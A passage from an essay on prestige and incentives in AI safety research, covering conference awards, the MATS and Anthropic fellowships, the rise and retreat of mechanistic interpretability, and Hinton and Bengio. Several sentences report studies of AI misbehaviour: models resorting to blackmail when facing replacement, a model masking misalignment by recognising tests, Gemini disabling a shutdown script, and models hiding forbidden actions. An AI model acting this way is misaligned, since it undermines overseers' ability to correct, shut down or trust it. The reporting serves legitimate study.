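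Other researchers may regard the track as an easier way in and discount the acceptance. ICML avoided this problem in its 2026 awards. The chairs drew candidates from every subject area but had them all compete for the same prizes, so *The Obfuscation Atlas* earned its honourable mention in competition with papers from other areas rather than in a separate safety category.

Safety and ethics also have their own conferences. In Roytburg and Miller's data, safety and ethics papers made up 5 to 7 percent of the papers at each of the three main conferences, but 86 percent at SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) and 92 percent at AIES (AI, ethics and society). These conferences give their own awards. MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Benjamin Lange* (2026) reports a law and policy prize for a paper on alignment and fiduciary duties, which are duties to act in another person's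 interest. Institutes are happy to publicise such awards, but a committee hiring a machine-learning professor is likely to care more about ICML.

Roytburg and Miller would prefer tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They point out that even IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. Their proposal might well produce better research, but it would be hard on young researchers, who would have to satisfy two sets of reviewers to earn credit that a purely technical safety paper can now bring at ICML.

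## Competitive fellowships such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Competitive fellowships provide a mentor and a stipend for a few months. Students need supervision and money for living expenses to produce a safety paper they can submit to ICML, and prize contests mostly left entrants to arrange both. A place on a well-known fellowship is now prestigious in itself.

Fellowships turn away most applicants, so a place shows that the fellow beat strong competition. Mentors are often researchers whose papers are well known in the field, and they may later write a reference or offer a job. Many fellows also leave with a paper. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a credential can help job applicants even if earning it teaches them nothing. Employers who can't observe ability directly can use the credential to guess who is good, as long as weaker candidates find it harder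 to get.

A fellowship that worked only as a signal would help employers choose among people who already wanted safety jobs, but it wouldn't add anyone to the field. To enlarge the field, a fellowship has to attract people who would have done something else, or make fellows useful sooner.

Researchers seem to treat MATS, the best-known safety fellowship, as one of the fellowships to work up to. In a count of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, 218 had been through MATS. Of those, 33 had done another fellowship first and 15 did one afterwards. The pattern was reversed for ERA, another research fellowship, where 8 of the 84 alumni had done another fellowship first and 17 did one afterwards.

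### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs 12-week fellowships, mostly in Berkeley and London. One or more mentors lead each "stream", which has its own research agenda. The mentors work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares choosing streams to applying to PhD supervisors.

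For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked applicants for their background, some written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed and wanted to do experimental work then took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Next they applied to as many streams as they liked. Mentors read the applications, often held interviews or set further tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants ranked the streams too, and MATS used both sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

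Fellows receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, plus travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. According to MATS, they can also spend up to $8,000 a month on computing, or $16,000 in technical streams. The terms have improved quickly. Fellows in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Mentors meet fellows for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck.

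Twelve weeks is not long to produce a paper, so MATS fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay for another six to 12 months at $7,680 a month. About 80 percent of those who apply succeed. In the summer 2025 cohort, 75 of 98 fellows stayed on, so for most of them the program lasts nine months or more.

### How hard it is to get in

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 cohort:

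| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The cohort had about 120 places, enough for 5.4 percent of applicants. MATS waitlisted the 63 applicants whom mentors had ranked but who did not get an offer.

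About one in 17 of the 2,203 applicants got an offer. A low acceptance rate partly reflects how easy it is to apply, and some applicants probably had little chance. Of the 804 whose applications reached the mentors, about one in six got an offer, which is still tough competition but sounds less forbidding.

Transformer reported in 2025 that applications had risen about 20-fold in three years, and compared the admission rate to Harvard's. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in a discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* that the program accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants, slightly more than in summer 2026. Growth may have stalled, although MATS also ran an autumn cohort in 2026, which gave people another chance to apply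 that year.

### What happened to the alumni

MATS has 631 alumni and reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. Many of them might have done so anyway. In an earlier survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen were probably already heading for the field. But 78 percent of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" could include even a small chance.

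A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS warns that the alumni who chose to respond were disproportionately engaged and successful. The survey's employment categories also look unreliable. Among the 18 respondents in the latest group, 94 percent were counted as working for an AI safety organisation and 100 percent for a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors.

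The survey is more useful on what alumni thought MATS had done for them. Better research or technical skills got the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Alumni therefore credited reputation and contacts, with 75 mentions in total, more than twice as often as skills. They can only guess why an employer hired them, but this is what Spence's theory would predict.

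Publications can be counted without surveying fellows. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has figures for 295 fellows whose last cohort was between the fifth and the eighth. Of these, 203 (69 percent) had published at least one paper after the programme. In the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 had done so, but they had had only about six months to publish.

### Applicants just above and below the cut

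None of these figures shows how fellows' careers would have gone without the fellowship. The best evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off. The two groups should be about equally good on average, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose that after 18 months, 75 percent of applicants who barely got in work on safety, compared with 60 percent of those who barely missed (both figures are invented). The fellowship's effect would be 15 percentage points. In a cohort of 126, about 95 people would be working on safety, but only about 19 of them because of the fellowship.

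An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. MATS has published much more about its selection than most programmes, but its analysis covers only the people it admitted. The 63 people on the waiting list are the obvious comparison group, and many of their later jobs and papers would be easy to find online.

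A standard regression discontinuity study would still be awkward. The sharpest cut-off in summer 2026 was the score that decided which applicants reached the mentors, but mentors hardly ever ranked the lowest scorers who got through, according to MATS (2026). Nearly all applicants close to the cut-off, on either side, therefore failed to get a fellowship, and comparing them would not show the fellowship's effect. The study would have to use the mentors' rankings, which vary from stream to stream.

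Comparing the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list avoids this problem, but the groups are small. In the invented example, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the effect. Pooling several cohorts would reduce it. Some people on the waiting list will also have joined another fellowship, and for them the study would compare MATS with its rivals rather than with no fellowship.

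Even a good study of applicants who were narrowly rejected would provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who may do most of the valuable research and are the most likely to have succeeded without help. A fellow who gets a safety job may also simply have taken it in place of another good candidate, and only the employer could tell us whether that happened.

A lottery among strong applicants would give cleaner evidence. But MATS's mentors volunteer their time and expect to choose whom they supervise, so many would probably refuse. Following up with people on the waiting list would require nothing from mentors, and MATS has no good reason not to do it.

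For now, funders rely mostly on surveys and interviews. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that these suggest "large and predictable effects" on people who now work in the field. The effects may well be large, but the funder is asking people it helped, who can't observe what they would have done otherwise.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

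Anthropic has run its own fellowship since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on an experimental project that an Anthropic researcher has proposed, and aim to publish the result. They get $3,850 a week, more than twice the MATS stipend, though Anthropic doesn't list housing in its terms. They also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship and over 35 percent later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Some of this work can establish a young researcher's reputation. For example, one group of fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another group showed that a model can pass on a preference for owls to a second model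 through lists of numbers.

According to one posting, over 40 percent of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers, and a later posting gave a range of 25 to 50 percent. Both figures are consistent with about a third of fellows accepting offers, but they mostly measure how Anthropic hires. Four months of joint research works as a very thorough job interview, and the company might have found some of the same people through an ordinary one.

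The programme initially covered only safety. An early posting was aimed at people who were "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" and wanted to move into safety research. By September 2026, USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, was advertising five tracks to its students: safety, security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems and performance, and economics and policy.

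Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Fellows on that track may build training tasks for safety, but they may also build tasks that improve Claude, Anthropic's model, in their own areas of expertise. Anthropic describes some of the projects as "capabilities-focused" in its posting. The systems and performance track sounds like work on making models faster or cheaper to run, which would also count as capabilities research.

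The name "Anthropic Fellow" now covers both safety research and work that can involve improving the product, so on a CV it no longer shows which kind of work someone did. According to the posting, Anthropic also considers candidates for every track by default, although it asks for their preferences. A student attracted by the programme's reputation for safety research could end up making Claude more capable. In the model with two pools of credit, a fellowship that adds equally to both pools brings more people into safety only while the safety pool is the smaller one. It doesn't make safety the more attractive choice for someone who can join either track.

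Anthropic has been fairly open that its Fellows Program now includes capabilities projects. Constellation, a partner organisation in Berkeley, supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows itself and plans to separate the applications. Safety researchers also need people who understand reinforcement learning. Whether the safety field has lost anyone to the change depends on how many fellows each track takes, and Anthropic doesn't break down its total of 200 by track.

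Pay could matter more than a shared fellowship name. In October 2026, Anthropic advertised a four-month fellowship for philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts, mostly with PhDs, to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their fields. *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers $100,000 to $167,000, compared with roughly $67,000 for four months at the Anthropic Fellows Program's ordinary weekly rate.

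### Fellowships for established academics

Professors are unlikely to move to Berkeley for 12 weeks on a student's stipend. Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for the SafeBench prizes, funds academics where they already work through its AI2050 fellowships. It chose 28 fellows in 2026, six senior and 22 early-career, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The previous year's 28 fellows shared $18 million over three years, an average of about $214,000 a year each.

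If getting AI researchers to change topics takes an extra $1 million a year, as it did for the biomedical scientists in Myers's study, AI2050 mostly pays people to do more of what they were already interested in. That can still help someone who wants to work on safety and can't otherwise fund it. Early-career fellows in 2024 received up to $300,000 over two years, at a stage when many academics are trying to get tenure.

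AI2050, too, funds both safety research and other AI work. Francis Bach, a senior fellow in 2026, will develop ways to check whether an AI system has enough evidence to justify an action. Sahar Abdelnabi, an early-career fellow, will study the danger of AI agents trusting each other too much. Bernhard Schölkopf, by contrast, will work on systems that learn by experimenting and help with scientific discovery. Universities and institutes announce all these fellowships as honours, so safety researchers get the same sort of recognition as their colleagues in capabilities.

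Anthropic has tried paying much more to people who are willing to leave their field. Its Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to work on making AI safe and beneficial, and it requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic pays residents at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for stays of six weeks to six months. That rate is much closer to the sums Myers's results would suggest.

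### Do they choose the right people?

One critic who replied to Kidd's essay thought the median MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. The critic wrote that by the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Jobs in machine learning pay so well that ambitious applicants learn to look like whatever the selectors want, so selecting for technical skill will bring in technically skilled fellows who may not understand the risk.

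Kidd disagreed. He said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience, and he thought the critic was noticing a shift from theory to experiments. He added that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen.

MATS's later analysis supports neither very well. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But the mentors also changed and may have wanted different things, so a flat average could hide a change in either direction.

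In the same analysis, applicants in three cohorts who scored higher on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. MATS took this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but it doesn't quite follow. If nearly everyone admitted can code well, the remaining differences may not matter much, and anyone who got in with a low score must have been impressive in some other way. The test could still be useful for excluding people who can't code. Information in the applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, so employers shouldn't treat a narrow rejection as strong evidence against an applicant.

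Outsiders may be at a disadvantage. MATS used a language model to score applications for experimental work in summer 2026. Research skills counted for half the score, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the streams they wanted, so such an applicant with otherwise perfect marks would score 0.8 instead of 1. References from people at AI safety organisations also predicted success better than any other kind.

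Favoring applicants with relevant experience and the right referees makes sense for mentors who have 12 weeks to produce a result. It is less helpful for bringing in strong researchers who had planned to do something else, because they are the least likely to have either. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes overlook, and many of its applicants must fit that description, but its scoring formula tended to favor people who already had the experience and referees.

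### Mentors and rejected applicants

Fellowships can't grow just by admitting more people, because each mentor can supervise only a few. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 or so fellows. Many more people volunteer to mentor, but MATS considers too few of them good enough. By Kidd's figures, it accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Lowering its standard for mentors would probably make the fellowship less prestigious as well as less useful.

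Another commenter on Kidd's essay objected that MATS had replaced nearly all of its mentors working on the hard parts of alignment with people whose projects were easier and useless. That is a harsh judgement of many researchers, but the choice of mentors does matter a great deal for the field's direction. For this reason, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes each advertised project as a bet.

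The field will also need more people with the experience to lead fellows in their next jobs. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If there aren't enough experienced people to lead them, a fellowship will count for less on a CV, much as a single conference paper now counts for less than it once did.

Selective programmes also discourage people. More than 2,000 applicants to MATS in summer 2026 got neither an offer nor a place on the waiting list. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post by someone who had been rejected several times, argues that some good candidates give up on the field. The post compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Nearly all of them told people to apply again, and almost half suggested BlueDot's introductory AI safety courses, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already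 taken them and only just missed a place.

Some programmes do better. ML4Good, which runs introductory training, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. A colleague of the post's author reached the last stage at MATS and received long, specific comments on their test, though a language model wrote much of the feedback.

Nobody seems to know how many rejected applicants leave the field, but many reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 returning applicants in summer 2026, about a quarter of the total, and finds that they did better than newcomers. They may have improved since their first attempt, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied.

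### Status for founders

In his essay, Kidd argues that the safety community gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who found organisations or run programmes. Research roles often bring higher pay and better access to offices and advisers. The founders people do admire, such as Adam Gleave and Beth Barnes, mostly have research-heavy roles. Talented organisers therefore become researchers or leave, although Kidd thinks the field needs new organisations before it can take on many more researchers. He runs one of the field's organisations himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

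*AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* similarly argues that most training programmes select and produce researchers, so the field has too few people who can run organisations or argue its case in public. Even jobs outside research tend to go to former researchers.

The critic who thought MATS fellows were getting worse also had doubts about founders. They pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. They predicted that if the field encouraged more young people to start companies, many would sell training tasks to the big AI developers. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic answered that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that more such companies would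 appear.

The critic also wanted founders to have written seriously about alignment first. A company that makes a bad product loses its customers, but a safety nonprofit can pursue a useless plan for years as long as its donors like it, so its leaders need good judgement about the research. This is a strong argument for respecting founders who understand the subject. But MATS would have no fellows without the people who recruit mentors, find offices and get visas, so it is a weaker argument against respecting them.

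MATS now has a Founding and Field-Building track for people who want to start safety organisations. It will compete for applicants with the experimental track, which 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants chose in summer 2026.

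## Mechanistic interpretability as a fashionable safety topic

For several years, the fashionable topic among fellows was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute. In 2024 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, said it was the topic that most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed one of the field's founders for the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

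The topic is a good test of what prestige can do, because two of its best-known teams have since changed course and explained why.

### Credit for explaining

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in Circuits, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field. The series appeared in Distill, an online journal that published explanations so that researchers would get credit for them. Conferences mostly reward new results, so someone who spent a month making an existing result clear had little to add to a CV. Distill suited Olah's subject especially well because a result in that field is itself a clear explanation of a network.

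At the time, researchers usually interpreted an image classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to its answer but doesn't show how the network used them. Olah wanted a name that set his approach apart. He and his colleagues studied individual neurons and the connections between them, looking for "circuits", small groups of parts that together do one identifiable job.

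Distill stopped publishing in 2021, but several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and began a similar series about language models on its website. One of their best-known findings, "induction heads", helps explain why a model given the text ABABA predicts that B comes next. Some parts of the model look for an earlier A, and others attend to the B that followed it. Other researchers can test an explanation like this by interfering with those parts and seeing whether the prediction changes.

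Much of the early work used small models, so a student without a company's computers could discover something new. The work also produced striking pictures through feature visualization, in which a computer generates the image that most strongly activates a particular neuron. Some neurons seemed to respond to things as specific as whiskers. The pictures were more impressive than informative. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* opens with an audience asking a speaker what the point of all this was, and the speaker says of feature visualization, "it's pretty but is this useful?"

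### Anthropic, mentors and free pizza

Mechanistic interpretability has a famous sponsor in Anthropic. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the field often turns its focus to whatever Anthropic has just worked on, and one promising result from the company in 2023 led to a flurry of papers on the same technique. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

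Anthropic also credits newcomers by name. In October 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, is the first author, ahead of Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team. The June edition had featured another fellows' project in the same way. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, but they give early-career researchers a rare chance to address the whole field.

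Outside the company, the MATS training program became a main route into the field for people with no background in machine learning. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide to the subject. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, gave millions in grants. Student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals.

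Until mid-2023, researchers shared most of this work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publishing it because they feared it would advance capabilities. When they did submit papers, the work suited machine learning conferences because reviewers could check the experiments. The field also held its own workshop at ICML in 2024. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several nonprofits. Such a mixed group would probably not have written about MIRI's Agent Foundations.

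Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the three main conferences from 2020 to 2022, by number of papers, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 (28 percent) were on interpretability and nine were on control. The interpretability count includes some work that is clearly not mechanistic.

In December 2026, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams advertised by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each by theme to see which topics the field was training new researchers in. Garg named mechanistic interpretability first when describing the results. Lists like these show what mentors want to supervise, which may differ from what applicants would choose.

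### Old methods under a new name

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. Their workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences. They trained "probes", simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains particular information, and they studied single neurons. When Olah and his colleagues turned from images to language in 2021, they took up much the same questions and methods, mostly without knowing this literature.

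Saphra and Wiegreffe, both from NLP, give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and watches how the output changes. Nanda's guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had first applied it to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing things. One of them, Jacob Andreas, wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

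Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strictest requires a claim about which internal parts cause the behaviour, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also mean work by one community, whatever its methods, or all interpretability research. NLP researchers had good reasons to adopt the label. "Students need advisors," Saphra and Wiegreffe write. "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some of the field's apparent growth therefore came from people relabelling similar work they were already doing.

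Credit had gone to the people machine learning researchers read, much as it went to Schelling rather than Sakoda. This put NLP at a disadvantage. More than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any NLP conference.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), supporters of the mechanistic approach replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models. This reply has some merit. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach new and crucial in computer vision, and they credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of components interact, whereas earlier studies had described components one at a time. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, which helped the NLP researchers too. But that popularity does little to make up for the lack of citations to a researcher's earlier work.

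### Did Anthropic and its funders choose the fashion?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is harsher. He thinks the field got far more attention than its results deserved, and he blames "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the source of that phrase, argues that the returns on more than a decade of effort have been "roughly nonexistent".

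Part of the argument is that an advanced model's learned parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fits in a paragraph. If anyone could compress the model's behaviour that far, they could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same job. Any short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This argument is strong against trying to explain a whole model, but weaker against examining a model's internals to answer one narrow question, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested.

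In 2021, researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a single task. Those parts performed worse when the team changed the task's format slightly, so the explanation was incomplete at best.

The list of failures includes saliency maps, which is a little unfair, since Olah chose the word "mechanistic" partly to distance himself from them. Hendrycks also has a rival method to promote, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual parts. When he and others published it in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised the work but complained that it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years, so Anthropic's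 admirers were evidently not the only people ignoring the NLP literature.

Hendrycks is right that sponsors mattered, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the same grants and the same habit of following Anthropic. But money and Anthropic's approval can't fully explain the enthusiasm. AI Frontiers adds that mathematically inclined people like the idea of a complete, detailed explanation. Those people would have found the subject attractive without the funding or the approval, though fewer could have made a living from it.

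### Idealists and professors

Another critic worries that interpretability can help companies build better networks by showing them where their current ones are inefficient. Companies therefore have a reason to steer idealistic people towards interpretability, and training programmes prepare those people for prestigious, well-paid jobs. Newcomers then copy whoever looks successful. The critic compares these researchers to Apollo engineers, who could believe they were working for science while the same technology helped aim missiles at Soviet cities.

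The critic advises asking who will cite a paper rather than whether one can imagine a good use for it. For example, the critic quotes the designers of Hyena, who used tests from mechanistic interpretability to guide their design of a less compute-intensive alternative to the attention mechanism in language models. Supporters of the field also acknowledge the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists capability gains among the field's risks. Amodei presents some uses outside safety as benefits, such as helping scientists understand the patterns an AI finds in DNA and protein data.

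A mathematician at the University of Melbourne gave the best reply in an online discussion of whether to publish interpretability work. The mathematician said that many colleagues published large numbers of papers that safety researchers would call capabilities work. If persuaded to try alignment or interpretability, these colleagues would do it because it was "intrinsically interesting or likely to be high status", and they would drift towards topics that also helped capabilities. The mathematician still thought this would be progress, because they would publish something either way.

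The critic and the mathematician have different recruits in mind. Suppose an interpretability paper advances capabilities a third as much as an ordinary capabilities paper (the figure is invented). A professor who switches from capabilities work to interpretability then advances capabilities two thirds less, and any benefit to safety is extra. An idealistic graduate who chooses interpretability over control advances capabilities by that third with each paper, and the field loses the control work they would have done. The same prestige attracts both, so its net effect depends on how many there are of each, which nobody has counted.

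### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team said it would instead work directly on problems that mattered for the safety of very capable AI and measure its progress by experiment.

Much of their disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, a technique Anthropic had made fashionable in 2023. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

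The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers compared these by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activity from a given number of features, and the team found designs that scored better. But nobody knew how good a score had to be, or what a better score made possible. The field had a public metric of the kind that had helped capabilities research win credit, but it had little to do with safety.

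Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. But they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify how much the field had invested in it.

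Their favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but only because the model had become better at recognizing tests. A five-person team under Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple subtraction, although many more people had worked on them for years.

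Nanda and colleagues admitted that interpretability researchers, themselves included, had a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. They described one case in which they resisted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, which looked like a desire to survive. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down came first, it always complied. They never had to look inside the network, which might slightly disappoint an ambitious researcher.

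Some readers objected that breakthroughs often come from curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have justified his work by its future uses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simple methods on a practical task, they will keep whatever scores well and lose interest in understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do because they find that kind of work the most appealing.

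### Anthropic follows

A year later Anthropic, the topic's main sponsor, made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the company's team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was going well enough that Anthropic had built monitors on it. The team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

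Lindsey's other reasons concerned demand for interpretability work. New models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". DeepMind's team had mostly lost confidence in its old plan, whereas Anthropic's also had new and urgent work to do.

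Some researchers still hold the original ambition. In 2026 the company Goodfire reported that individual neurons were easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. If a model's predictions depend mostly on a few neurons at any moment, people may have abandoned neurons for sparse autoencoders too soon. The post also cautions that nobody knows whether the methods work on the big companies' private models.

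### Prestige before results

Mechanistic interpretability first gained prestige through real results. Circuits was new in computer vision, and induction heads impressed even the NLP researchers who later complained. But most of the growth came afterwards, when the benefit to safety was still only hoped for. By DeepMind's own account, the field put more effort into sparse autoencoders than their usefulness justified, and it took well over a year to learn this. The priority rule is supposed to reward achievement, but researchers in this field gave one another credit for elegant methods and for papers on what Anthropic had just published, so credit was a poor guide to what would work.

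A kinder interpretation is that the fashion trained people. Nanda and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have skills, tools and tastes that transfer to other safety problems. When Anthropic suddenly needed people to investigate a misbehaving model, it already had an experienced team, which it could not have hired in a month. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of 18 research directions since 2005, finds that money and attention rarely arrive together and often come years apart. If so, some researchers will always have to enter a field before its results can justify it, and prestige is one way to attract them.

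But the skills argument doesn't justify everything people did while acquiring the skills. Probes and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its internal activity) have proved to be among the most useful methods, and both have roots in the NLP work that the newcomers overlooked. A student in 2021 could have learned about probes from existing papers. The fashion probably brought in many more people than those papers would have, but a good number of them spent a year or two improving a score that turned out not to matter.

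## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the public standing of AI research

Mechanistic interpretability became popular mostly through young researchers and one company. In 2023 safety research gained two far more famous supporters, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They had done much of the work that made modern AI possible, and both began using their reputations to warn that nobody knew how to control it.

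### From deep learning to extinction risk

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network that broke records in image recognition. Google bought the company they formed around it, according to the National Academies' *New Heroes* (2026). Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. Bengio is now the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

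In May 2023 Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

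The sentence was easy to sign because it didn't mention a cause or a remedy. Even someone who thought MIRI's mathematics was useless could sign it. That helped attract an impressive list of signatories, but students couldn't learn from the list which kind of safety research the signatories would admire.

Hinton was more specific after he won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. At the Nobel banquet, he said nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. He called for urgent research on how to stop such beings from wanting to take over, which is a fair description of alignment research.

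Bengio has put more of his effort into building institutions. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain to review the scientific evidence. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the second edition as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The Montreal nonprofit aims to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio (2026) reported in an open letter to the staff of AI companies that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work by October 2026.

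### Lending a platform

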